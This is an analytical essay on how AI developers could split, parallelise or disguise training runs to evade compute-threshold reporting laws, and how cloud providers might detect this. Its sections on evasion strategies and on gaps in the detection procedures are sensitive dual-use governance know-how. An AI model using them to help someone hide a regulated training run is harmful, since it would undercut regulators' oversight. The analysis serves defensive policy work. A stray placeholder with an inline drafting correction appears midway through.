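# Threat models for evasion of compute reporting rules: what they assume about cloud providers and evaders

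## Compute reporting rules and the practice of structuring

A compute reporting rule is a law that requires an AI developer to report to a government, or to publish certain documents, once the computation used for a model passes a fixed amount, called the compute threshold. Compute structuring is the practice of splitting or altering computing work to avoid a duty that would apply to the whole. The name comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up a cash deposit so that no piece is large enough for the bank to report.

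The European Union and California have compute reporting rules in force, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. Most developers rent at least some of their machines, so much of the debate about structuring concerns cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity. The danger from structuring depends on what those companies can see of a customer's work, whether they compare records, and what the customer can do in response.

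### Training compute

Each model that these rules cover consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer feeds data through it, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

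The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which measures a chip's performance, then corresponds to the car's speed. The American rules also count operations on whole numbers (integers), so a developer gains nothing under them by switching number formats.

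For Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, there is a simple estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token.

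Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the Californian threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would reach 10^26 at about 42 trillion tokens.

A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so N should count only those. The formula 6ND also leaves out the computation used to produce answers during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers.

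The same total can also be calculated from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an architecture-based approach, usually 6ND, and a hardware-based approach, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. If the developer in the example uses 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% of that speed, the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and needs 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. Only the developer knows N and D for certain, but the owner of the machines knows which chips were used and for how long, so any outside check of the developer's figure has to start from the hardware.

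Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons why lawmakers chose training compute as a trigger. It tracks performance, a developer can estimate it before training, and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Large amounts of it also cost millions of dollars, so a threshold does not affect small firms and academics. They also regard it as a filter that should prompt closer scrutiny, because it is only a rough measure of danger and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. The European Commission also calls it an imperfect proxy.

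Using a finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed and only the forward pass runs, at about 2N operations per token. A 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes around 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 45 billion such answers would match the training run. A popular service can reach that number, so a large computing bill does not prove that a customer is training anything. Since inference for customers does not count toward a training threshold, an evader has a reason to disguise training as inference.

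Few companies can afford to build and run the data centres needed to train frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite a training cost of around $100 million per frontier model, from research published in 2024, and expect it to rise. Other developers rent computing power from cloud providers, usually through an arrangement called infrastructure as a service. The customer states how many machines of which kind it needs and for how long, the provider reserves them, and the customer runs its own software on them. The provider keeps the hardware, the network and the billing records, so a third party with its own records stands between the developer and the regulator.

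### The thresholds and their legal status

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in US policy. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, to keep the federal government informed about their training activities, who held the model's parameters, how the parameters were protected, and the results of safety testing. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

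The order had a second threshold, for capacity. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second in theory. At that theoretical speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, it takes about a month.

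The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and would require the same reports from foreign resellers. For domestic developers, the order relied on self-reporting.

Section 4.2, which contains these duties, does not specify whether compute from separate training stages is added together. A regulator would probably have read "a quantity of computing power" as the total for the finished model, but the section does not settle whether later fine-tuning counts or whether several linked runs count as one. The question is now historical because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on frontier models, does not restore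 the threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks companies to take part in a voluntary review and selects models by their ability in cyber operations.

The EU's AI Act is in force and sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The duty to report falls on the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. (The Act calls this company the "provider", which does not mean a cloud provider.) According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. The company may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a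 model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, though companies whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The word "cumulative" means that compute from different stages is added together. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as long as they serve to improve the model before release. The Commission's guidelines apply the same approach to smaller models derived from larger ones. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, a developer who compresses a large model into a smaller one must count the compute used for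 both the original model and the compression. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

California's rule is the most explicit about training in stages. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Under SB 53, a person who intends to use that much compute becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as training starts. Someone who plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in four equal parts is a frontier developer from the start of the first part.

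Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and must also publish a safety framework and send the Office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the requirements therefore apply only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds, and that in October 2025 outside analysts counted only a few models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

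SB 53 places no duty on cloud providers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed one, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, according to AEI_PLACEHOLDER.

[Correction: the bracketed placeholder at the end of the last sentence is my drafting error. The sentence should read: "New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws of their own, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)." The section continues below.]

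California's law is also among the targets of a federal Justice Department task force on AI litigation, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### Structuring in finance and in computing

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, under rules that go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A customer with $40,000 in cash who deposits $8,000 on each of five days gives the bank no single transaction to report. In 1986 Congress made it an offence to split up transactions for the purpose of evading the report, even if the money was obtained legally. The offence is now in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. A shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 every evening because that is the day's takings does not commit it.

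In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid off a casino debt with cashier's checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still show that the person knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it.

Seferis and Fist compare the practice to structuring in finance and define compute structuring by its purpose, which is to avoid regulation. A developer might split the work over time, split it among machines running at once, or disguise it. As in banking, the splitting is harmful only because it keeps the authorities from learning information the law was meant to give them.

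Compute reporting differs from bank reporting in who files the report. A bank reports on its customer, so a customer who wants to avoid a report has to arrange deposits in a way that misleads the bank. Under SB 53 and the AI Act, the developer reports on itself, so a dishonest developer could just not report. Splitting the work helps that developer only if someone else could notice a large run. The literature on structuring therefore assumes that cloud providers keep records and pass them on, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing only partly exists.

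Intent also matters less where the rule adds up compute across training stages. A Californian developer that passes 10^26 operations in four parts owes the same documents as one that does so in a single run, whatever its reasons, though splitting can hide that it owes them. Intent would matter more under a rule like Order 14110, with no wording on stages, or under a law that punished the splitting itself, which SB 53 does not.

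### Hard cases

Under this definition, structuring has three elements: the duty would apply to the work as a whole, someone splits or alters the work, and they do so to avoid the duty. Ordinary engineering can resemble structuring even though it lacks one of these elements.

A firm that falls below the reporting threshold because it found a better training method has not structured anything, since there was no larger training run to split up. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today might need 10^26 a year later. Using the better method is not structuring even if the firm chose the size of its run with the threshold in mind, much as a person may lawfully withdraw only $9,000 because that is all they want to spend. The regulator may still receive no report on a capable model, but the remedy is to move the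 threshold. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, and the Commission must adjust the European threshold when technology requires it.

A firm that trains in stages for engineering reasons does not have the purpose of evading the rules. Developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume later, such as after a hardware failure, and they treat pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as separate jobs. The firm must still add the stages together where the law requires it, but from outside its jobs may look the same as an evader's. The detection procedure that Seferis and Fist propose ends with the label "to-be-inspected", and measurement can establish little more than that. Establishing purpose takes other evidence, such as internal messages or accounts under different names that serve no technical need.

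The hardest of these cases is adapting an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because two companies each do part of the training. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the earlier example, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In California, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount, which, read literally, excludes a company that adds a little training to another company's model. If the two companies act independently, neither is structuring. If one trains the first part and releases it by arrangement so that the other can complete the training, they are carrying out a single project, which fits the definition of structuring. Financial law deals with the same problem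 by covering people who act together or on one another's behalf. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but has no similar provision for their compute.

How much compute an evader saves by starting from an open model depends on the model's size. Seferis and Fist point out that if dangerous abilities appear only at 100 times the compute of current models, starting from a current model makes a negligible difference. Starting from an open model already near the threshold would save a great deal of compute.

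Chip smuggling is a separate offence from structuring. A smuggler breaks export law by moving controlled hardware to a buyer who is not allowed to have it, however the chips are then used. A structurer may be entitled to use the machines but hides the size of the computing job. Some export rules now also cover rented machines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one such rule, issued by the US in November 2026, which requires licences for data centres that serve certain foreign customers. The two problems overlap when smuggled chips give an evader computing capacity that appears in no cloud provider's records.

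### The parts of a threat model

Whether structuring would succeed depends on the evader and the system of oversight. The standard way to analyze such questions in computer security is with a threat model, a description of what is protected and from whom, what that adversary can do, what the defender can observe, and whom the defender trusts. A threat model for compute reporting rules has the same parts.

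- What is protected is the regulator's knowledge that someone is training, or has trained, a model above the threshold. A threat model should also fix what counts as failure, since a report that arrives two years late may be worth little.
- The adversary is the evader, a developer who wants to train such a model without the required report. Its motive, money, time and technical knowledge all limit what it can attempt.
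- The evader's position determines what it can tamper with. A cloud tenant rents capacity and controls only its own software. A hardware operator owns or runs the machines, and so controls what anyone measures on them.
- The defender's view begins with provider visibility, meaning what a cloud provider can technically measure and may lawfully examine. Much of it is telemetry, routine readings such as power draw and memory use that do not reveal the customer's data or code.
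- Records from one provider may show only a fraction of a customer's work. The defender's view is wider if know-your-customer checks establish who controls each account, and if providers pool their records so that someone can compute a customer's total.
- Trust covers everyone whose word the defender accepts without checking. A cloud provider might be careless, might value a large customer more than a regulator's good opinion, or might belong to the evader.

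These parts depend on one another. Pooled records are of little use against an evader who owns its data centre, and a tenant's skill at disguising a job matters less if the provider can still use its readings to distinguish training from other work. Two analysts can therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the danger, because one assumes the evader is a customer of a large, cooperative cloud company and the other assumes it is a firm with its own machines.

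## Five assumptions behind the claim that structuring can be detected

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could detect structuring, largely from records they already keep. Their March 2026 paper, which follows a 2025 workshop version, concludes that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement".

Seferis and Fist state their assumptions about providers and evaders, describe two detection procedures, and reason about whether each evasion strategy would get past them. They did not run the procedures on real or simulated jobs, so they have no measured detection rate or count of false alarms, and their conclusion depends on whether their assumptions hold.

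### What Seferis and Fist assume

Most of the threat models' assumptions about providers come from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, which proposed that cloud companies keep records of large AI jobs and check them on behalf of regulators.

They first assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model, though they say the exact number does not matter much. Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

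But the reporting rules apply to any run above a fixed number of operations, and many more companies may be able to host such a run. Epoch AI also estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and analysts use it as a unit.) The 29% outside the five companies comes to about 4.6 million. At 40% of peak speed, some 32,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so 4.6 million would be enough for about 140 such runs at once. Some of those chips sit in small clusters and some of their owners rent nothing out, so 140 is an upper limit on the number of providers that could host one. Because the legal threshold is fixed while data centres grow, that number will probably grow too, even if only a few providers can host the largest runs.

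Seferis and Fist also assume that providers can record certain measurements without reading a customer's code or data. These include the hardware a customer reserves and for how long, traffic between machines and in and out of the cluster, power draw, and how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers collect most of these measurements for billing and maintenance, though only some take readings from individual machines.

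Two further assumptions are that providers know who their customers are, through know-your-customer checks, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist treat the identity checks as largely in place. They think the main obstacle to fuller reporting is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. Providers might also start exchanging records voluntarily.

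The last assumption is that the evader is in a hurry. They suppose a developer will want to finish training within about 18 months, and typical runs take about 100 days. They don't try to make covert training impossible, and they call the result "effectively safe" if monitoring stretches the work to three years or more, because the state of the art will have moved on by then. That reasoning applies less well to an evader who wants a particular dangerous ability and can wait for it than to one who wants to compete at the frontier.

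The provider runs both procedures, so it has to be honest, and the evader has to be a customer with no large data centre of its own. Seferis and Fist leave this condition off their list.

### The strategies they consider

Seferis and Fist sort the possible strategies into three classes:

- Sequential splitting divides one training run into jobs that follow one another, each starting from the partly trained parameters that the last one produced. They regard it as the most straightforward and cheapest option, because the training itself hardly changes and only the logistics do.
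- Parallel splitting spreads one run over several accounts or providers at the same time. Each account trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the copies exchange updates.
- Masking makes a training job look like something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

An evader can combine them, for instance by masking each piece of a sequential split.

### Sorting the jobs

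The provider begins by sorting jobs according to whether they could be training. It asks the customer what the job is for, and if the customer answers "training", it accepts that. For every other job it compares three quantities with fixed limits:

- the total number of operations, calculated from the hardware and the running time
- the number of operations per second
- the bandwidth between machines, meaning how much data they can pass to one another each second

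A job that reaches all three limits gets the label "training". A job that reaches one or two gets "potentially training", and a job below all three gets "non-training".

Bandwidth is on the list because the machines in a large training run have to keep exchanging updates. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes the same assumption behind proposals to cap the bandwidth between chips, namely that large-scale training needs sustained, fast communication among many chips and inference needs much less.

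The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold to catch the pieces of a split run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26. A run just above the threshold would then have to be split into more than about a hundred equal pieces for each piece to fall below the limit.

They give no figure for the limit on operations per second, but they explain how to set it. A customer who stays below it should need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. For a model of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, or 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, the limit is

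R = 10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second.

About 1,100 H100s running at peak speed reach that rate. A cluster of that size is roughly a hundredth of the size that Executive Order 14110 required owners to report. The procedure relies here on the assumption that the evader is in a hurry. An evader who can wait four years can stay below R, while one who wants the model in 18 months needs about twice R.

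Heim and colleagues had already argued that providers need to track the rate of compute use as well as the total. A developer who splits a model's training between two providers may never reach the reportable total with either, but still has to use compute fast enough to reach it across both.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

Once the jobs are sorted, the provider or the central body adds up those of a single customer. It takes every job that could be training and, for each stretch of time that the records cover, makes three sums:

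1. It adds up jobs that follow one another. If their combined operations reach the legal threshold, or their combined rate reaches R, the customer gets the label "to-be-inspected".
2. It adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, called D, and applies the same two tests.
3. It adds up mixtures of the two, to cover a run that someone has split both over time and among accounts.

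Suppose a customer runs five jobs one after another, each of 3 × 10^25 operations over 30 days, under a rule with a threshold of 10^26. Each job is below the threshold but well above 10^24, so the sorting step marks all five as possible training. The running total is 9 × 10^25 after three jobs and 1.2 × 10^26 after four, so the customer crosses the threshold during the fourth job. The finished model will have used 1.5 × 10^26. The procedure also counts jobs that a customer has booked but not begun, so the label could come before the fourth job starts.

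The rate test labels the customer sooner, on the first job. A job of 3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days runs at about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is eleven times R.

The published procedure has a gap here that is easy to close. Its input is a list of running and booked jobs, and it doesn't mention finished ones. An evader who books each job after the previous one ends would never have more than one job on the list, and the total would never exceed 3 × 10^25. Seferis and Fist clearly intend to count earlier jobs, since they describe adding up everything from the start of the earliest job to the end of the latest. Anyone using the procedure has to keep records of finished jobs for at least the 18 months they allow the evader, and preferably for the three years they want to force on it.

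The sum also cannot show whether the five jobs trained one model. A company that trains five separate models in a row, each with 3 × 10^25 operations, produces the same total and gets the same label, though it owes no report under a 10^26 rule. To tell this company from an evader, an inspector has to find out whether each job started from the parameters that the previous one produced, and providers do not record that.

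### One customer under several names

Seferis and Fist claim that their method works against sequential splitting, because it makes no difference whether a customer runs the work as one job or as several. The example supports this claim for a single customer whose records are all in one place.

However, the sum is calculated separately for each customer identifier. If three of the five jobs are recorded under one identifier and two under another, the totals are 9 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25, and neither reaches the threshold. This can happen because the customer uses names that nobody has connected, or uses two providers that do not compare records. Identity checks and pooled records therefore have to be used together. Pooling the records of two apparently unrelated companies still gives two small totals, as do thorough identity checks at two providers that do not share records.

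Both assumptions are weaker than the measurement assumption. Seferis and Fist point out that providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, and infer that providers essentially know who runs what. Heim and colleagues, whose work they build on, are more cautious. They note that customers can falsify much of this information, and that a well-funded evader may require the kind of investigation that banks make of high-risk clients, including who ultimately owns the company. The law may push providers toward such checks. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described a US bill that could lead to rules requiring cloud companies to verify their buyers and end users, though for export control.

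Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already suggested that providers pool information to spot customers who split their purchases of computing power across companies. Seferis and Fist add that providers could protect privacy by exchanging customer identifiers instead of legal names. This only helps if providers arrive at the same identifier for the same customer, so someone still has to match customers across providers.

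Even if no one links the jobs, a sequential splitter still faces two obstacles. The first is the rate test. Splitting a run over time does not slow it down, so each of the five jobs in the example exceeds R, whatever name it runs under. But an inspector then learns very little from the label. The inspector finds a customer with one job of 3 × 10^25 operations, which is lawful and needs no report, and has to work out that the job continued someone else's.

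The other obstacle is the small number of providers. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above current models, an evader training a next-generation model needs more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and there may not be that many. Providers don't need to exchange records for this obstacle to exist, but each must be able to link all the accounts a customer holds with it. The obstacle only applies to runs far above the threshold. Under a 10^26 threshold, a run of 10^27 operations needs more than ten providers, while the run of 1.5 × 10^26 in the example needs only two.

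The claim about sequential splitting holds if identity checks and pooling both work. If either fails, the claim holds only for very large runs, or if the regulator is willing to investigate every customer above R in some depth.

### Whether masking can only add

Seferis and Fist claim that the sorting step is good enough to withstand masking, for two reasons. First, it does not need to be precise, because a wrong "potentially training" label leads only to an unnecessary inspection. Second, they argue that masking is "additive", meaning that an evader can add fake activity to a training job but can never reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs, so a job that exceeds the limits will still exceed them when disguised.

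This is convincing for total operations. The provider calculates them from the hardware and hours on the customer's bill, and Heim and colleagues rate such records as highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Leaving chips idle does not lower the calculated total, because the customer still reserves them. An inefficient training method raises it.

There is also some evidence that effective disguises take a lot of extra compute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre whose operator tries to hide training from an outside power meter. Only one of the eight strategies they tried defeated their detector, and in small training experiments that strategy needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. With that overhead, a run of 10^26 operations would grow to between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^26, making it harder to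 keep below any limit on the total. The power readings were synthetic and the training runs small, so the figures may not carry over to a frontier run.

The rate is less secure, because an evader can lower it by taking longer. Here the argument again relies on the evader's deadline.

The claim that the measured quantity cannot fall is wrong as a general statement about bandwidth, because low-communication training reduces the data that machines have to exchange. Heim and colleagues also list disguises that lower a reading, such as using memory or computing capacity less fully than normal, and expect all of these to reduce efficiency. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 20 families of disguise, several of which lowered a reading, against a program that classifies jobs from telemetry. Early versions of the program missed many disguised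 jobs, but versions retrained on examples caught most of them.

None of this defeats the sorting step as Seferis and Fist wrote it. A job counts as potential training if it reaches any one of the three limits, so an evader who cuts the bandwidth is still over the limit on total operations. The breadth of this rule protects the procedure more than any fact about masking does, but it also means that the procedure marks a great many honest customers.

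### The price of a false alarm

Seferis and Fist assume that needless inspections impose little burden. They reason that only a few providers and a few companies can afford frontier training, so there are few customers to inspect.

That would be true if the limits were set at the level of frontier training, but they have to be much lower to catch the pieces of a split run. A thousand H100s at peak speed reach 10^24 operations in under twelve days. They also come close to R, and a customer who reaches R with jobs marked as potential training is labelled "to-be-inspected" however many operations it runs in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The other 12 million would make about 11,000 clusters large enough to reach R. Certainly fewer customers than that rent enough to reach R, since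 many of these chips are in far larger clusters or are used by their owners. But there are very unlikely to be only a handful, and they include companies that only run finished models for the public.

The bandwidth limit may be even less selective. Seferis and Fist suggest setting it at about the speed of the best connections between AI chips. If a provider compares the limit with the links' capacity rather than their actual traffic, nearly every job on a modern AI cluster will reach it.

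How much this matters depends on what an inspection involves, which Seferis and Fist do not specify. Asking a customer for an explanation is easy, but an evader can lie. Checking the explanation may require access to code or parameters, which providers are not normally allowed to look at. In the United States, inspections could also be subject to constitutional limits on searches. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that courts may treat a provider as an agent of the government if the provider has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data.

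Heim and colleagues judged that even a 5% error rate might be "prohibitively high" in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly marked 3.06% of non-training samples as training, and at that rate 10,000 ordinary jobs would still produce about 300 false alarms. Power meters can also produce false alarms because, as Kimpson and colleagues note, other loads with a regular cycle can look like training.

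Seferis and Fist's two reasons for trusting the sorting step therefore depend on each other. If inspections are cheap, the provider can keep the broad rule and masking hardly matters. If they are expensive, the provider needs a finer test that separates training from inference by its pattern of activity, and masking can work against that test. Rahman and Tajdari write that "the compute-structuring defense collapses" if tenants can pass training off as other work. This is too strong for the procedure as published, which does not use activity patterns, but it fairly describes any version that spares most honest customers an inspection.

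A provider could combine the broad rule with a finer test, using the rule to list customers for inspection and the test to decide whom to inspect first. A well-disguised evader would then be at the bottom of the list, so listing it would help only if the inspectors eventually got that far.

### Parallel splitting and the failure case

Seferis and Fist say that their method detects parallel splitting unless the parallel jobs can train almost independently of one another.

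In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates about as large as the model itself after nearly every step. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so one copy would send about 800 petabytes over a million training steps. Seferis and Fist propose estimating D as the size of a frontier model times the number of updates, then lowering it by a few orders of magnitude for safety. In this example, D would be 800 terabytes after a thousandfold reduction.

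They knew that low-communication methods had cut the traffic about 500-fold, but gave several reasons why these would not help an evader. Even a thousandfold cut would leave a large amount of data to send. A training job normally exchanges nothing with the outside world, so any such traffic would be suspicious, and its regular intervals would make it easy to recognize. The methods had also worked only on models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, far below frontier scale, using four servers of eight chips each.

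The point about scale is the most outdated. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a low-communication training project has since reached 72 billion parameters and compressed its updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality. The regular timing is not dependable either. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) describe a run over the internet whose machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and they think a developer could probably disguise the pattern.

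External traffic may also stop being suspicious. Rahman cites a study that found developers could link large data centres across thousands of kilometres to get around local power limits. If honest developers do this routinely, data flowing between two sites will be weak evidence of intent.

That leaves the amount of data. In the example, cutting the traffic a thousandfold brings it down to 800 terabytes, exactly the value of D, so detection depends on how far below the usual level the regulator sets D. A lower D catches training methods that exchange less data, but it also links more pairs of jobs that exchange data for ordinary reasons, such as copying a dataset.

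Detecting parallel splitting depends more on pooled records than detecting sequential splitting does. When the two halves of a run are with different providers, each provider sees data going to an outside address but cannot tell what is at the other end. Kryś and colleagues conclude that detection will be challenging unless providers share information. The test on the rate does not solve this problem, because parallel splitting divides the run's speed as well as its total compute. If the run is split across enough unlinked accounts, each can stay below both limits.

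Seferis and Fist themselves identify a failure case, which is training that needs almost no exchange of data. In their example, researchers trained the parts of a mixture-of-experts model (the experts) separately, then combined them with some fine-tuning. Seferis and Fist respond that nobody has shown this at the frontier, where developers train the combined model as a whole. They add that detection would be harder still if an evader could split a run into a hundred equal jobs instead of ten. For a run of 10^26 operations, each of the hundred jobs would use 10^24, exactly the limit they suggest for the sorting step.

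This case is more serious than the others because it does not depend on hidden identities. The procedure adds parallel jobs together only if they exchange more than D. Ten jobs that exchange less are counted separately, even if one customer runs them all with one provider under its real name.

Seferis and Fist recommend that government institutes follow research on decentralized training closely, and say that hardware that can attest to what it is computing may become necessary. More simply, a regulator could drop D and add up all of a customer's possible training jobs, whether or not they exchange data. Heim and colleagues observe that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single job it could have run. Regulators would then have to inspect every company that trains several mid-sized models at once, which is affordable only if inspections are as cheap as Seferis and Fist assume.

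## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's work

The effort an inspection takes depends on how much the provider already knows. Discussions of provider visibility tend not to distinguish between what a provider can measure, what it collects, and what its contracts and the law let it examine or pass on. A single reading can fall into one of these categories but not another. For example, an AI chip can produce a reading every second of how busy it is, but a provider that has handed the whole chip to a customer may have no access to that reading.

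Heim and colleagues sort the information about a computing job into levels, from the customer's order down to the job's code and data. Information at the deeper levels reveals more about the job, but providers collect less of it. The researchers interviewed providers from October 2023 to February 2024, so practice may have changed since.

### The order and the bill

Every provider records what a customer has ordered, including the speed of the links between the chips, because it needs this information to set up the machines and send a bill.

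A provider can use these records to estimate compute from the hardware and the running time. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical compute budget, because it gives the amount of computation the customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second for 60 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the Californian threshold. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 5.2 × 10^25, about half the threshold, but the customer's bill would be the same.

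A provider cannot tell from a customer's bill what the chips were doing, but Heim and colleagues think a large order with very fast links makes training more likely and could justify a closer look.

### Traffic and power across the cluster

The provider runs the network switches and the power supply, so it can measure how much data each pair of machines exchanges and when. It also meters the data that enters and leaves the cluster, and sometimes charges for it. It controls the network even in "bare metal" rentals, where the customer gets an entire machine and runs all the software on it.

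Machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job, so these readings help the provider work out which machines belong to it. They also give some indication of the job's type. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data between machines in recognizable patterns, and send little data to the outside world. Inference load usually varies more because it follows user demand.

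A provider can clearly tell a busy machine from an idle one by its power draw. Power draw gives a rougher estimate of the number of operations, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, and the provider would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip.

None of these readings reveals what the machines send one another, and they cover only the provider's own cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that progress in distributed training works against any oversight that needs a view of the whole cluster.

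### Readings from single machines

The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), each with its own sensors and counters. Some give general readings, such as temperature, memory use and the share of time the chip is busy. Others, called performance counters, record the instructions the chip carries out. They can count operations by number format, which would let the provider measure the compute used directly and distinguish AI from most scientific computing. Heim and colleagues note that it would be unusual for a provider to collect such detailed counts on an individual customer.

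The gap between what providers can measure and what they collect is widest at this level. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research using machine-level data from their own clusters, so large-scale collection is possible, but what a provider can collect depends on how the customer rents the machine. Providers usually manage their machines through a hypervisor, software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. A customer who needs whole GPUs can use "pass-through", which connects the GPU directly to the customer's virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, the hypervisor then cannot monitor the GPU's performance, and only software inside the virtual machine can. Google Cloud accordingly tells users who want GPU readings to install a monitoring program on each virtual machine. Heim and colleagues also describe these readings as difficult to collect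 on bare metal, where the customer rents a physical machine without the provider's hypervisor.

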